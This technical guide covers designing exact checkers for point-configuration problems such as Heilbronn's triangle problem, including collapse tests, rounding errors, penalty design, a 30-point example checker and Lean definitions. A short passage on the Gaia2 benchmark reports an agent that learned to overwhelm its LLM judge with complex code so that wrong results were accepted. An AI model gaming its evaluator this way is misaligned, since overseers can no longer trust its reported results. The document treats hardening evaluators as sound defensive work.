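For a fixed region, the checker doesn't need a separate collapse test if it computes the triangle areas exactly and takes the minimum over all triples. A repeated point or a collinear triple makes this score zero. Erdős's construction shows that a positive score is always possible, so an optimal set contains neither.

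The checker still has to count the points, because removing a point can't lower the minimum triangle area, and three points at the corners of a triangular region score 1, the highest possible value. It also has to confirm that the points lie in the region, or a search could raise the score without limit by spreading them out.

A good score also limits how close larger groups of points can be to a line. Suppose a configuration in the unit square has smallest triangle area H, and m of its points lie in a horizontal strip of height t. Stretching the strip to the full height of the square multiplies its areas by 1/t, so H/t can't exceed the best score for m points. For the best-known nine-point set, H is about 0.0549, so a strip containing three of its points must be at least 0.11 high, and one containing five must be at least 0.285 high. Monji, Modir and Kocuk (2025), in *Solving the Heilbronn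 Triangle Problem using Global Optimization Methods*, found such limits by solving smaller Heilbronn problems, while Sudermann-Merx derived them by stretching.

All of this fails if the checker skips triples with zero area because they are "not triangles", as in this line of Python:

`score = min(a for a in areas if a > 0)`

One collapsed configuration of 11 points in a triangle of area 1 has ten points evenly spaced along one side, including both ends, and the last at the opposite corner. Of the 165 triples, 120 lie on the side, and the checker skips them. The other 45 include the opposite corner, and the smallest of these triangles has area 1/9. The collapsed configuration therefore scores about 0.111, more than three times the 0.0365 of AlphaEvolve's genuine configuration.

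The false score equals the upper bound 1/(n − 2), so comparing it with the bound wouldn't reveal the error. It is also the highest score that distinct points can reach with this checker, because the proof of the bound uses only triangles with non-zero area.

Repeated points score even higher. If four of the 11 points are at one corner of the region, four at the second and three at the third, a triple that uses all three corners has area 1. Every other triple contains a repeated point and has area 0. The checker discards the zeros, so the score is 1.

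A test for exact duplicates doesn't solve this if the checker skips every area below a tolerance such as 10⁻⁹, because the points at each corner can be distinct but within 10⁻¹⁰ of one another. In an equilateral triangle of area 1, whose side is about 1.52, any triple with two points from the same cluster then has area below 10⁻¹⁰. The checker skips those triples too, so the score is again almost exactly 1.

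The Heilbronn score depends on the smallest triangle formed by any three points, so a nearly collinear triple keeps the score low. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* shows the best 11-point set from a search that stalled. Three of its points lie almost on a straight diagonal, and the small triangle they form determines the score.

### Hull-normalised scores and squeezing

In the hull-normalised version, the checker must reject a set that lies on a line before dividing, because its score is 0/0.

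A set that is only close to a line is different, because squeezing the plane doesn't change its score. Squeezing replaces every point (x, y) by (x, sy), where s is positive. Each product in the orientation determinant contains one horizontal and one vertical difference, so squeezing multiplies the determinant, and therefore the triangle's area, by s. The hull of the squeezed points is the squeezed hull, which can be cut into triangles, so its area is also multiplied by s. The factor cancels when we divide the triangle's area by the hull's.

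The score is therefore the same for every positive s and undefined at s = 0. In exact arithmetic, a nearly flat set scores the same as its stretched version.

An absolute area threshold can wrongly reject a valid set that has been squeezed. AlphaEvolve's 13-point configuration has a smallest triangle of area 0.0309 when its hull has area 1. If we scale it by 10⁻⁸ in one direction, the smallest triangle has area 3.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. A checker that treats areas below 10⁻⁹ as zero will reject the squeezed copy, although it has the same score as the original.

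### Thirteen points in six rows

Squeezing does cause trouble when the checker stores coordinates as ordinary floating-point numbers. Suppose we squeeze the 13 points until all their heights lie between 1 and 1 + 10⁻¹⁵. Double-precision numbers just above 1 are 2⁻⁵² apart, or about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. After rounding, only six heights are possible:

1, 1 + 2⁻⁵², 1 + 2 × 2⁻⁵², …, 1 + 5 × 2⁻⁵².

The 13 stored points lie in only six rows, so at least three of them share a row. The true score of the stored points is therefore 0, although the original points score 0.0309. The error happens before the checker computes any area, so even exact arithmetic on the stored numbers gives 0.

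The problem comes from combining small differences with a large offset. Heights between 0 and 10⁻¹⁵ would not cause it, because doubles are much closer together near zero.

Rounding can also make the score too high. A common way to compute a polygon's area, the shoelace formula, adds up xᵢyᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₊₁yᵢ around the boundary and halves the result. Let u = 2⁻⁵³ as before, and take the corners of a very thin rectangle:

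(0, 1), (5, 1), (5, 1 + 2u), (0, 1 + 2u).

Its area is 5 × 2u = 10u. But doubles near 5 are 8u apart, so the computer rounds 5 × (1 + 2u) = 5 + 10u to 5 + 8u. The four terms of the formula come out as −5, 8u, 5 + 8u and 0. Their sum is 16u, which gives an area of 8u.

If the checker subtracts coordinates before multiplying, it avoids this error for the triangles and computes the correct area, 5u, for each. The computed score is 5u/8u = 0.625, but the true score is 0.5, which is also the upper bound 1/(n − 2) for four points.

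The remedy is to rescale the points to a standard shape before rounding them, then score the stored numbers exactly. One way to rescale them starts by finding the three points that form the triangle with the largest area. If that area is zero, all the points lie on a line and the checker rejects them. Otherwise, an affine map sends the three points to (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The absolute value of each other point's new coordinates is the area of a triangle in the set divided by the largest area, so every coordinate lies between −1 and 1.

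In this shape, rounding to doubles changes each triangle's area by less than 10⁻¹⁵. The smallest triangle in the 13-point set has an area of at least 0.015, so the set's score is accurate to about 13 digits.

The rescaling has to happen before the heights are rounded. If the program has already rounded them to six values, stretching the plane moves the rows apart but leaves three points in one of them. The program that prepares the submission can rescale, or the checker can do it with fractions read from the submitted text. A checker that also computes the score from those fractions, as the section on exact arithmetic described, doesn't need to rescale.

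### How published evaluators handle invalid points

The evaluator from *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery*, covered in the section on simplex volume, checks shape and finiteness so that a search can't win with too few points or undefined coordinates.

For fixed regions, Georgiev and colleagues moved every outside point onto the boundary before computing the smallest triangle area. This can't produce a false score by itself, because the checker scores the moved points, which are therefore the ones to publish. If three of them land on the same side or two on the same corner, the score is zero.

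Moving points onto the boundary may also help the search, because good configurations have many points there. Sudermann-Merx (2026), in *Heilbronn's Problem in the Unit Triangle*, finds that the best seven-point set in a triangle has six points on the boundary.

Some checkers instead accept points that are slightly outside. Suppose a checker for an equilateral triangle with side 1 accepts points up to 10⁻⁶ beyond each side. The accepted region is then a triangle with about 0.0007 per cent more area. Any configuration can be enlarged to fill it, which raises a score of 0.0365 by about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, enough to make a tie with the record look like an improvement.

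For triangular regions, the checker can avoid both this tolerance and the irrational height of the equilateral triangle. An affine map can turn any triangle into any other, and it multiplies all areas by the same factor, so the normalised scores don't depend on the triangle's shape. De Comité and Delahaye (2009), in *Automated Proofs in Geometry*, used this to compute upper bounds without rounding. They replaced the region with a right triangle with two equal integer sides, so that every area in their calculation was an integer. In a right triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), a point is inside or on the boundary if x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 1, which a program can check exactly when the coordinates are fractions.

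The same fact shows that considering only equilateral triangles makes no difference to AlphaEvolve's 11-point result. Georgiev and colleagues note that they made this restriction, while the website with the earlier record allowed any triangle of unit area.

Two other evaluators report a ratio to a published record. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* uses the unmodified evaluator from OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and scales the result so that 1.0 matches the best published construction. *SMCEvolve* (2026), a paper on another program-search system, uses the same scale for 11 points in an equilateral triangle and 13 points in a convex region of area 1. A score of 1.0 ties with AlphaEvolve, and a higher score is an improvement.

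Such ratios require both areas to be in the same units. The equilateral triangle in *SMCEvolve* has side 1 and area 0.433, while AlphaEvolve's 0.0365 is for a triangle of area 1. Scaled to the smaller triangle, the same configuration has a smallest area of 0.0158. Dividing 0.0158 by 0.0365 would give 0.43 for a tie instead of 1, and dividing 0.0365 by 0.0158 would give 2.3.

A benchmark with too few digits can also make a tie look like an improvement. If a checker divides by 0.0365 when the record is 0.03653, resubmitting the record configuration gives a score of 1.0008. The checker should therefore compute the benchmark from the record's coordinates with the same code that scores submissions.

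A score of zero can have more than one cause. In some of the searches in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, the evolved programs treated a hard constraint as a soft penalty, and the evaluator gave most of their later versions 0.0 for breaking it. A valid set with a collinear triple would also receive 0.0. For ten runs with Llama 3.1 8B, the average final score was 0.0000 under two of the search methods tested. An error message alongside the zero would show whether the points were outside the region, missing or collinear.

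### Records and the tolerances behind them

AlphaEvolve improved three records. It placed 11 points in a triangle so that any three of them form a triangle with at least 0.0365 of the outer triangle's area. Its hull-normalised scores are at least 0.0309 for 13 points and 0.0278 for 14. It matched the best-known hull-normalised values for up to 12 points but didn't beat any record for the square.

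In 2026, Sudermann-Merx found a 15-point configuration in the square with a smallest triangle area of about 0.02121, replacing the record Peter Karpov set in 2011. Tej Stead now maintains the record tables on a website that verifies every submission in exact arithmetic.

A ten-point example shows why exact verification matters. The best configuration known in the square, found by Comellas and Yebra in 2002, has a smallest triangle area of 0.0465374. When Sudermann-Merx ran the solver Gurobi on this case, it reported 0.0465383, which would have been a new record, but the coordinates it returned have a smallest triangle area of 0.0465365, slightly below the record. Monji and colleagues had earlier reported the same value as Gurobi, and the true smallest area for their points was also below the record.

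The discrepancy comes from the solver's tolerance. Gurobi treats the smallest area as a separate variable z, which must be no larger than any triangle's area. By default, Gurobi accepts violations of up to 10⁻⁶, so the reported z can exceed the true minimum. A checker avoids this error by recomputing all 120 areas from the coordinates.

### Certified optima and exact coordinates

A search can only show that a score is possible. Both Sudermann-Merx and Monji and colleagues used global optimization to show that no configuration does better. The solver divides the possible configurations into smaller and smaller groups. It computes an upper bound on the score for each group and discards the group if that bound is no higher than the best score found so far.

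The absolute value in the area formula makes the smallest triangle area difficult to maximize, because a triangle's vertices may run clockwise or counterclockwise. Sudermann-Merx gives each triple of points a binary variable for its orientation. The model then maximizes z, requiring it to be at most the signed area of each triple or the negative of that area, depending on the triple's variable.

Most of the speed comes from knowing which points lie on the boundary, which follows from an argument about affine maps. If a parallelogram with less area than the square contained all the points of an optimal set, an affine map from the parallelogram to the square would enlarge every triangle, so the set would not be optimal. The square must therefore be a smallest-area parallelogram containing the points. From this, Sudermann-Merx derives a pattern with five boundary points, plus two special cases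 that contain adjacent corners of the square and need separate runs.

With this pattern, the main nine-point run took about eight minutes on a laptop. Monji and colleagues had needed about 23 hours, most of it for preliminary computations. When Sudermann-Merx removed the pattern from the model, the upper bound was still 17 per cent from the best score after four hours. The ten-point case took 6.6 hours in total.

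The following table lists the best scores for regions of area 1:

| Points | Square | Optimality | Triangle | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | √3/9 ≈ 0.1925 | proven | 3 − 2√2 ≈ 0.1716 | proven |
| 6 | 1/8 = 0.125 | proven | 1/8 = 0.125 | proven |
| 7 | ≈ 0.0839 | proven | 7/72 ≈ 0.0972 | proven |
| 8 | (√13 − 1)/36 ≈ 0.0724 | proven | ≈ 0.0678 | numerical |
| 9 | (9√65 − 55)/320 ≈ 0.0549 | numerical | – | – |
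| 10 | ≈ 0.0465 | numerical | – | – |

"Numerical" means that the upper bound comes from a floating-point solver that stops when its bounds agree to within one part in 10,000. In his July 2026 paper on the triangle, Sudermann-Merx describes his result for eight points as apparently the first proof of optimality. But in his October 2026 paper on the square, he says that upper bounds of this kind are not mathematical proofs. By that standard, optimality for eight points in the triangle is still unproven. Chen, Zeng and Zhou had earlier established an upper bound of 0.067816 for this case, within 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ of the best-known score, but the computation took about 11,000 hours of processor time.

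The lower bounds for the square are rigorous because Sudermann-Merx converts the solver's decimals into exact coordinates. He first identifies the critical triangles, which all share the smallest area, and the points on the boundary. Setting the critical areas equal gives polynomial equations for the remaining coordinates. For ten points, these equations leave a curve of solutions, so he adds the condition that the common area is as large as possible along the curve. After solving the equations, he computes every triangle's area exactly to confirm that none is smaller than the claimed minimum.

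The last check is necessary because a plausible formula can be wrong. For nine points, one coordinate is 9/16 − 3√65/80. The expression (19 + 3√65)/166 has the same first five decimal places, 0.26016, but doesn't satisfy the equal-area equations.

Exact coordinates may also be impossible to write with square roots or higher roots. For eight points in a triangle, Chen, Zeng and Zhou conjectured that the optimum is a root of a polynomial of degree 7. Sudermann-Merx solved the equal-area equations numerically and matched this root to more than 250 digits. He also proved that it can't be written using only whole numbers, arithmetic and roots. If the conjecture is correct, a checker that accepts only such formulas can't represent the optimal configuration exactly. It would have to accept either the polynomial with an interval containing the right root, or decimals whose exact score is slightly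 below the optimum.

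## Choosing a test and writing it into the task and the checker

The quickest way to choose a collapse test is to find out what collapsed configurations would score without one. The author of a task can run the bare scoring function on four inputs: all points equal, all points evenly spaced on a line, a good configuration with one point listed twice, and a good configuration with one point moved onto the line through two others. The scores show what the checker needs:

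| Score of the collapsed set | What the checker needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst possible | no extra test | Heilbronn problem in a fixed region |
| Undefined | a test that the denominator is not zero | hull-normalised Heilbronn problem |
| Good, because an exact condition holds trivially | a test of every group that the condition uses | sets without a convex hexagon |
| Good, because an approximate condition holds too easily | a margin or a normalised score | equidistant polygon |
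| Good, and the problem allows it | no extra test | incidences between points and lines |

The first row assumes exact arithmetic and a score that doesn't skip triangles of zero area.

The four inputs can give different answers for the same task. The ratio of the largest distance to the smallest, for example, needs a distinctness test but no flatness test.

Some tasks also need to rule out answers that are too small. *Towards Learning-Guided Discovery of Extremal Geometric Constructions* (2026) describes searches that accepted only constructions with at least eight geometric objects, to keep the results non-trivial. In one of its problems, straight cuts destroy the rectangles they cross, and the score is the fraction destroyed. Constructions for that problem also had to lose at least two rectangles.

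### When collinear points are the right answer

General position is such a common assumption in geometry that an author may add it to a task out of habit, but it can rule out the best answer. For seven points in the plane, Bateman and Erdős proved in *Geometrical Extrema Suggested by a Lemma of Besicovitch* (1951) that the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest is at least 2, and that only a regular hexagon with its centre reaches 2. The centre is the midpoint of three diagonals, so three of the 35 triples are collinear, and a general-position rule would reject the only optimal answer.

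Tests on smaller cases would not reveal the mistake, because the best sets for four, five and six points contain no collinear triple. These sets are a square, a regular pentagon, and a regular pentagon with its centre.

It would also be hard to notice from the scores. Suppose the hexagon has side 1 and the checker requires every triangle to have area at least 10⁻⁶. Moving the centre by 2 × 10⁻⁶ towards the midpoint of a side satisfies this requirement and raises the ratio only to about 2.0000035. A search would report a slightly deformed hexagon as its best result, and that result would depend on the threshold.

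In the orchard-planting problem, collinear triples are the goal. It asks for n points with as many lines as possible that pass through exactly three of them. Nine points in a 3 × 3 grid give eight such lines: three rows, three columns and two diagonals. The following nine points give ten, which is the maximum:

(−2, 1), (0, 1), (2, 1), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0), (−2, −1), (0, −1), (2, −1).

When the score is the number of lines containing exactly three points, a general-position test would reject every configuration that scores above zero. The checker still has to guard against collapse. If it counts collinear triples instead, nine points on a single line score 84, when they should score zero because their only line contains nine points. Repeated points need a separate test, since two copies of a point are collinear with any third point.

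### The order of checks

A checker should usually run its tests in this order: finite numbers, number of points, distinctness, region, rank, conditions on small groups, and score. Most of these steps rely on earlier ones.

The check for finite numbers comes first because NaN can pass the later tests. Python's standard JSON reader accepts NaN as a number. A range test that rejects a coordinate if x < 0 or x > 1 also accepts NaN, since both comparisons are false. NaN is not equal to itself, so a comparison of coordinates treats two NaN points as distinct.

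The checker counts the points next because their number limits how long the later tests can take. A list of 10,000 points contains about 167 billion triples, so a checker that tests triples before counting points may not finish in a reasonable time.

The distinctness test must compare the numbers that the score will use. The strings 0.1 and 0.10 differ but give the same number, and the decimals 1 and 1.00000000000000001 become the same double. Any step that changes the points has to come before this test. For example, Georgiev and colleagues moved points outside the region onto its boundary in their Heilbronn experiments, which could put two distinct points on the same corner. Duplicates are harmless there, but in a task that rewards them, a distinctness test run before the move would miss them.

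The checker runs the rank test before any convex hull calculation because hull programs often stop with an error on flat input, and dividing by a hull area of zero is undefined. It checks conditions on triples or larger groups late because they take the most computation.

*The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of construction problems for language models, uses a similar order for a Heilbronn task with 46 points in a square. Models submit the points as pairs of integers from 0 to 10,000. The checker tests the number of points, their distinctness and their range, and then computes the exact smallest area among all 15,180 triangles. The distinctness test doesn't affect the score, but it helps the reader see why a submission failed.

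Recording the reason matters because a format rule can reject a correct answer. In another task from the benchmark, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash described a code (a set of strings) with rows of integers instead of the required strings of digits. Zhang reports that the answer scored zero, although the same rows in the right format give a valid code of 19,683 words.

### Rejection, penalty and normalisation

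Rejection treats all invalid sets alike, so it gives a search no direction. A set with one collinear triple is rejected just like a set with all its points on a line, even though the first is almost valid. This does little harm when valid configurations are easy to find. Georgiev and colleagues used rejection when packing n squares into a unit square to maximize their total side length. A packing scored minus infinity if any squares overlapped or stuck out of the unit square. AlphaEvolve matched the best known packings for seven values of n between 10 and 50, but missed them for some larger values. The experiment doesn't show whether rejection was the reason.

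A penalty can guide a search toward valid configurations, but the search can also settle on an invalid one if its better score outweighs the penalty. A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles on an n × n grid that leave exactly one uncovered square in every row and column. Georgiev and colleagues rejected overlapping tiles outright but used a finite penalty for rows and columns that broke the uncovered-square rule. They added |1 − u| to the number of tiles for each row or column with u uncovered squares, and lower totals were better.

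A single (n − 1) × (n − 1) tile breaks this rule badly because it leaves one row and one column completely uncovered. Its total is 1 + 2(n − 1) = 2n − 1, only 1 more than the total for an easy valid solution, which uses 2n − 2 tiles. For n = 36, the totals are 71 and 70, while the best valid solution needs 45 tiles. The penalty puts the easy solution ahead of this invalid one, but a smaller weight would reverse the order.

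Scaling the score can make such trades impossible. In another problem, Georgiev and colleagues searched for a large subset A of {1, …, N} that satisfies a condition on every pair of its members. The score was the size of A divided by N, minus the number of pairs that broke the condition. The first term is at most 1 and each bad pair costs 1, so only a valid set can have a positive score. For no-three-in-line sets, the corresponding formula is

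score = number of points ÷ n² − number of collinear triples.

The section on that problem showed that a penalty of 1 per triple is safe but leaves some scores ambiguous. With this formula, a positive score proves that the set is valid.

A trade is also impossible if the penalty is the whole score. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, describe EinsteinArena, a platform where AI agents submit solutions to public checkers and build on one another's results. One of its problems is the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the largest number of unit spheres that can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping. The checker fixes the number of spheres at 594, scales every centre to distance 2 from the origin and adds up

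max(0, 2 − distance between the centres)

over all pairs. The total is zero only if no two spheres overlap, and two identical spheres add 2 to it.

The agents could use this score to guide their search long before any configuration was valid. They reduced it from 0.156 to 0.0119 and later from about 10⁻¹⁰ to about 10⁻⁵⁰. Double precision could not measure such small overlaps. According to Together AI, where the paper's lead authors work, the team had to improve the checker overnight while agents were competing for first place. The checker now computes with 80 decimal digits.

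Extra digits of precision could measure the overlap but not remove it. One agent found that most inner products between the centres were close to simple integers and made them exact. This gave a provably valid set of 594 spheres, one more than AlphaEvolve's earlier record of 593. Later work extended the result to 604.

The formula needs a separate test for zero vectors, because scaling one to length 2 divides by zero. In NumPy the result is NaN, and Python's `max(0, NaN)` returns 0. Without the test, the checker would give a perfect score to 594 copies of the origin.

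Bianchi and colleagues report that they often had to strengthen their checkers against invalid solutions, numerical instability and overflow. They also require a new leader to beat the old one by a problem-dependent minimum, so that small floating-point differences between computers can't change the ranking.

Normalising the score removes the advantage of collapse while still showing which changes help. Dividing the equidistance error by the squared shortest side did this for the polygon problem. The normalised score is undefined when the denominator is zero, so it still needs a rule that rejects exact collapse. When the denominator is close to zero, rounding errors can dominate the quotient, as they did for the almost parallel cylinders.

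### A complete task and checker

Suppose the task is to place 30 points in the plane so that as few groups of four as possible form a convex quadrilateral. If we join every pair of points with a straight segment, each convex quadrilateral contributes one crossing, where its diagonals meet, so the task is to draw all the connections with few crossings. Points on a line contain no convex quadrilateral and would score zero. The condition concerns small groups, so the task needs a general-position test. The statement could read:

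> A submission is a list of exactly 30 points, each a pair of integers from 0 to 1,000,000 inclusive. No two points may coincide and no three may lie on a line. The checker tests both rules exactly. The score is the number of groups of four points that form a convex quadrilateral, and lower is better. If a list breaks a rule, the checker gives no score and reports only the first rule broken.

Rejection is suitable here because integer points chosen at random from such a large grid rarely contain a collinear triple. In pseudocode, the checker is:

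```text
check(points, n = 30, N = 1000000):
    if points is not a list of pairs of integers:
        reject "format"
    if length(points) ≠ n:
        reject "number of points"
    if two entries are equal:
        reject "repeated point"
    if any coordinate is < 0 or > N:
        reject "range"
    if all points lie on the line through the first two:
        reject "all points on one line"
```

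    for every three points p, q, r in list order:
        D = determinant of the 2 × 2 matrix with rows q - p and r - p
        if D = 0:
            reject "collinear triple" and report p, q, r
        side[p,q,r] = +1 if D > 0, otherwise -1

    score = 0
    for every four points p, q, r, s in list order:
        if side[p,q,r] * side[p,q,s] * side[p,r,s] * side[q,r,s] = +1:
            score = score + 1
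    return score
```

The last test works because the product of the four triples' signs shows whether the points form a convex quadrilateral. If they do, and are listed in order around it, all four triples turn the same way and the product is +1. If the fourth point lies inside the triangle of the other three, exactly one triple turns the other way, so the product is −1. Listing the points in another order doesn't change the product, because swapping two neighbours in the list reverses two of the signs.

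For 30 points, the checker computes 4,060 determinants and examines 27,405 groups of four points. No determinant exceeds 10¹² in absolute value, so each fits in a 64-bit integer. Multiplying four determinants instead of their signs could give a number as large as 10⁴⁸, which would overflow a 64-bit integer in NumPy.

The test for a single line is redundant, since the triple test would also reject a list of points that all lie on one line. It is there because it takes only 28 determinants and gives a clearer message.

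The statement and the code also have to describe the same problem. *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of Olympiad-level combinatorics, generates its checkers automatically and then audits them with the help of a language model. The audit compares the original problem with the checker's code and the steps in between. If the task itself is wrong, it is specified again, and if only the code is wrong, the checker is regenerated. For the 30-point task, an audit would check, for example, whether the code allows the coordinate 1,000,000, as "inclusive" requires.

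### Testing the checker

Six points make a convenient test because the best score is easy to prove. Esther Klein showed in 1933 that any five points in general position contain a convex quadrilateral. Six points contain six groups of five, and each quadrilateral belongs to two of them, so there are at least 6 ÷ 2 = 3 convex quadrilaterals.

One set that reaches this minimum is

(0, 0), (18, 0), (0, 18), (4, 4), (10, 4), (4, 10),

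a small triangle inside a large one of the same shape. With n = 6, the checker should give these verdicts:

| Submission | Correct verdict | Score without the collapse tests |
|---|---|---|
| The good set | 3 | 3 |
| Every point moved by (100, 200) | 3 | 3 |
| All coordinates multiplied by 50 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the x-coordinates multiplied by 50,000 | 3 | 3 |
| (4, 10) replaced by a second (0, 18) | reject: repeated point | 1 |
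| (4, 4) replaced by (5, 2) | reject: collinear triple | 2 |
| (0, 0), (1, 0), …, (5, 0) | reject: all points on one line | 0 |

Without the collapse tests, all three invalid sets would beat the proven minimum. The planted collinear triple is (0, 0), (5, 2) and (10, 4). No other three points in that set are collinear, so a checker that tests only some triples may miss it.

The fourth row represents a squeezed copy. Multiplying the widths by 50,000 gives the same shape as dividing the heights by 50,000, but keeps the coordinates as integers. The set is then 900,000 wide and 18 high, so a checker that required a thickness of at least 10⁻⁴ would wrongly reject it.

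The same seven submissions should get different verdicts in other tasks. In the hull-normalised Heilbronn problem, the set with the planted triple is valid and scores zero. In a task scored by the ratio of largest to smallest distance, even the flat set is valid, and the stretched copy should score differently from the original. If the region is fixed, the moved copy may fall outside it. The author should therefore write down the expected verdicts before running the checker.

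*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, tests its checker in a similar way. It starts with a correct sequence of actions and makes changes that should either keep it valid or make it invalid. In a training experiment, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its answers, which overwhelmed the language model judging them and led it to accept wrong results. An additional check on the style of the answers stopped this.

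A checker that reproduces known scores can still have defects. *NeuralCert* (2026), a project that computes rigorous bounds on the size of error-correcting codes, reports that tests of structural invariants found defects in its program that comparison with published values had missed. One was a matrix shifted by a column, which gave a bound of 32.0000887 instead of 32. For point configurations, scoring the moved, scaled and stretched copies is a test of this kind, because it checks that the score stays the same where the geometry requires it.

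A second checker, written separately, can catch programming errors in the first. Zhang's two checkers agreed on all 69 reference constructions and on every model answer that the first had accepted. But the second did not run on model answers that the first had rejected, so the agreement on model answers gives no evidence about wrongful rejection. For two of the fourteen families, Zhang also compared the checkers with exhaustive calculations on small cases, which can reveal both wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection.

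### The same conditions in Lean

An author can make the task's conditions unambiguous by stating them in Lean, a language for writing mathematical definitions and proofs that a computer can check. Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, already defines the necessary terms.

Mathlib's *Finite-dimensional subspaces of affine spaces* calls a set of points collinear if its `vectorSpan` has dimension at most 1. The `vectorSpan` consists of all linear combinations of differences between the points, so its dimension is the affine rank. By this definition, any set of one or two points is collinear.

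Mathlib's *Affine independence* uses weights instead. Points are affinely independent if, whenever the weights add up to zero and the weighted sum of the points is also zero, every weight is zero. The points are labelled, like the entries of a list, so the definition detects duplicates. If entries 1 and 2 are the same point, giving them weights 1 and −1 and every other entry weight 0 satisfies both conditions, so the points are not affinely independent.

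Three labelled points are affinely independent exactly when they are not collinear. The Mathlib change *more affine independence / collinearity lemmas* added versions of this fact for three points picked from a longer list by different labels, which is the form a general-position condition needs.

If `p` assigns a point in the plane to each of the labels 0 to n − 1, general position is:

```lean
∀ i j k : Fin n, i ≠ j → i ≠ k → j ≠ k →
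  ¬ Collinear ℝ {p i, p j, p k}
```

In d dimensions, the condition covers every group of d + 1 labels:

```lean
∀ s : Finset (Fin n), s.card = d + 1 →
  AffineIndependent ℝ (fun i : s => p i)
```

The weaker condition that the whole configuration spans the space is `affineSpan ℝ (Set.range p) = ⊤`, where `⊤` stands for the whole space.

Small changes to these statements can completely change their meaning. If the first condition doesn't require i, j and k to differ, it also covers i = j = k. The set then contains a single point, which counts as collinear, so no configuration with at least one point satisfies the condition. Lean would therefore accept a proof of almost any claim about nonempty configurations that satisfy it.

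The opposite error is to require only that no three distinct members of a set S are collinear. A set contains each point only once, so this version can't detect duplicates. A list of 30 entries that uses only two different points would pass, because S would have just two members. Adding `Function.Injective p`, which requires different labels to have different points, rules out duplicates.
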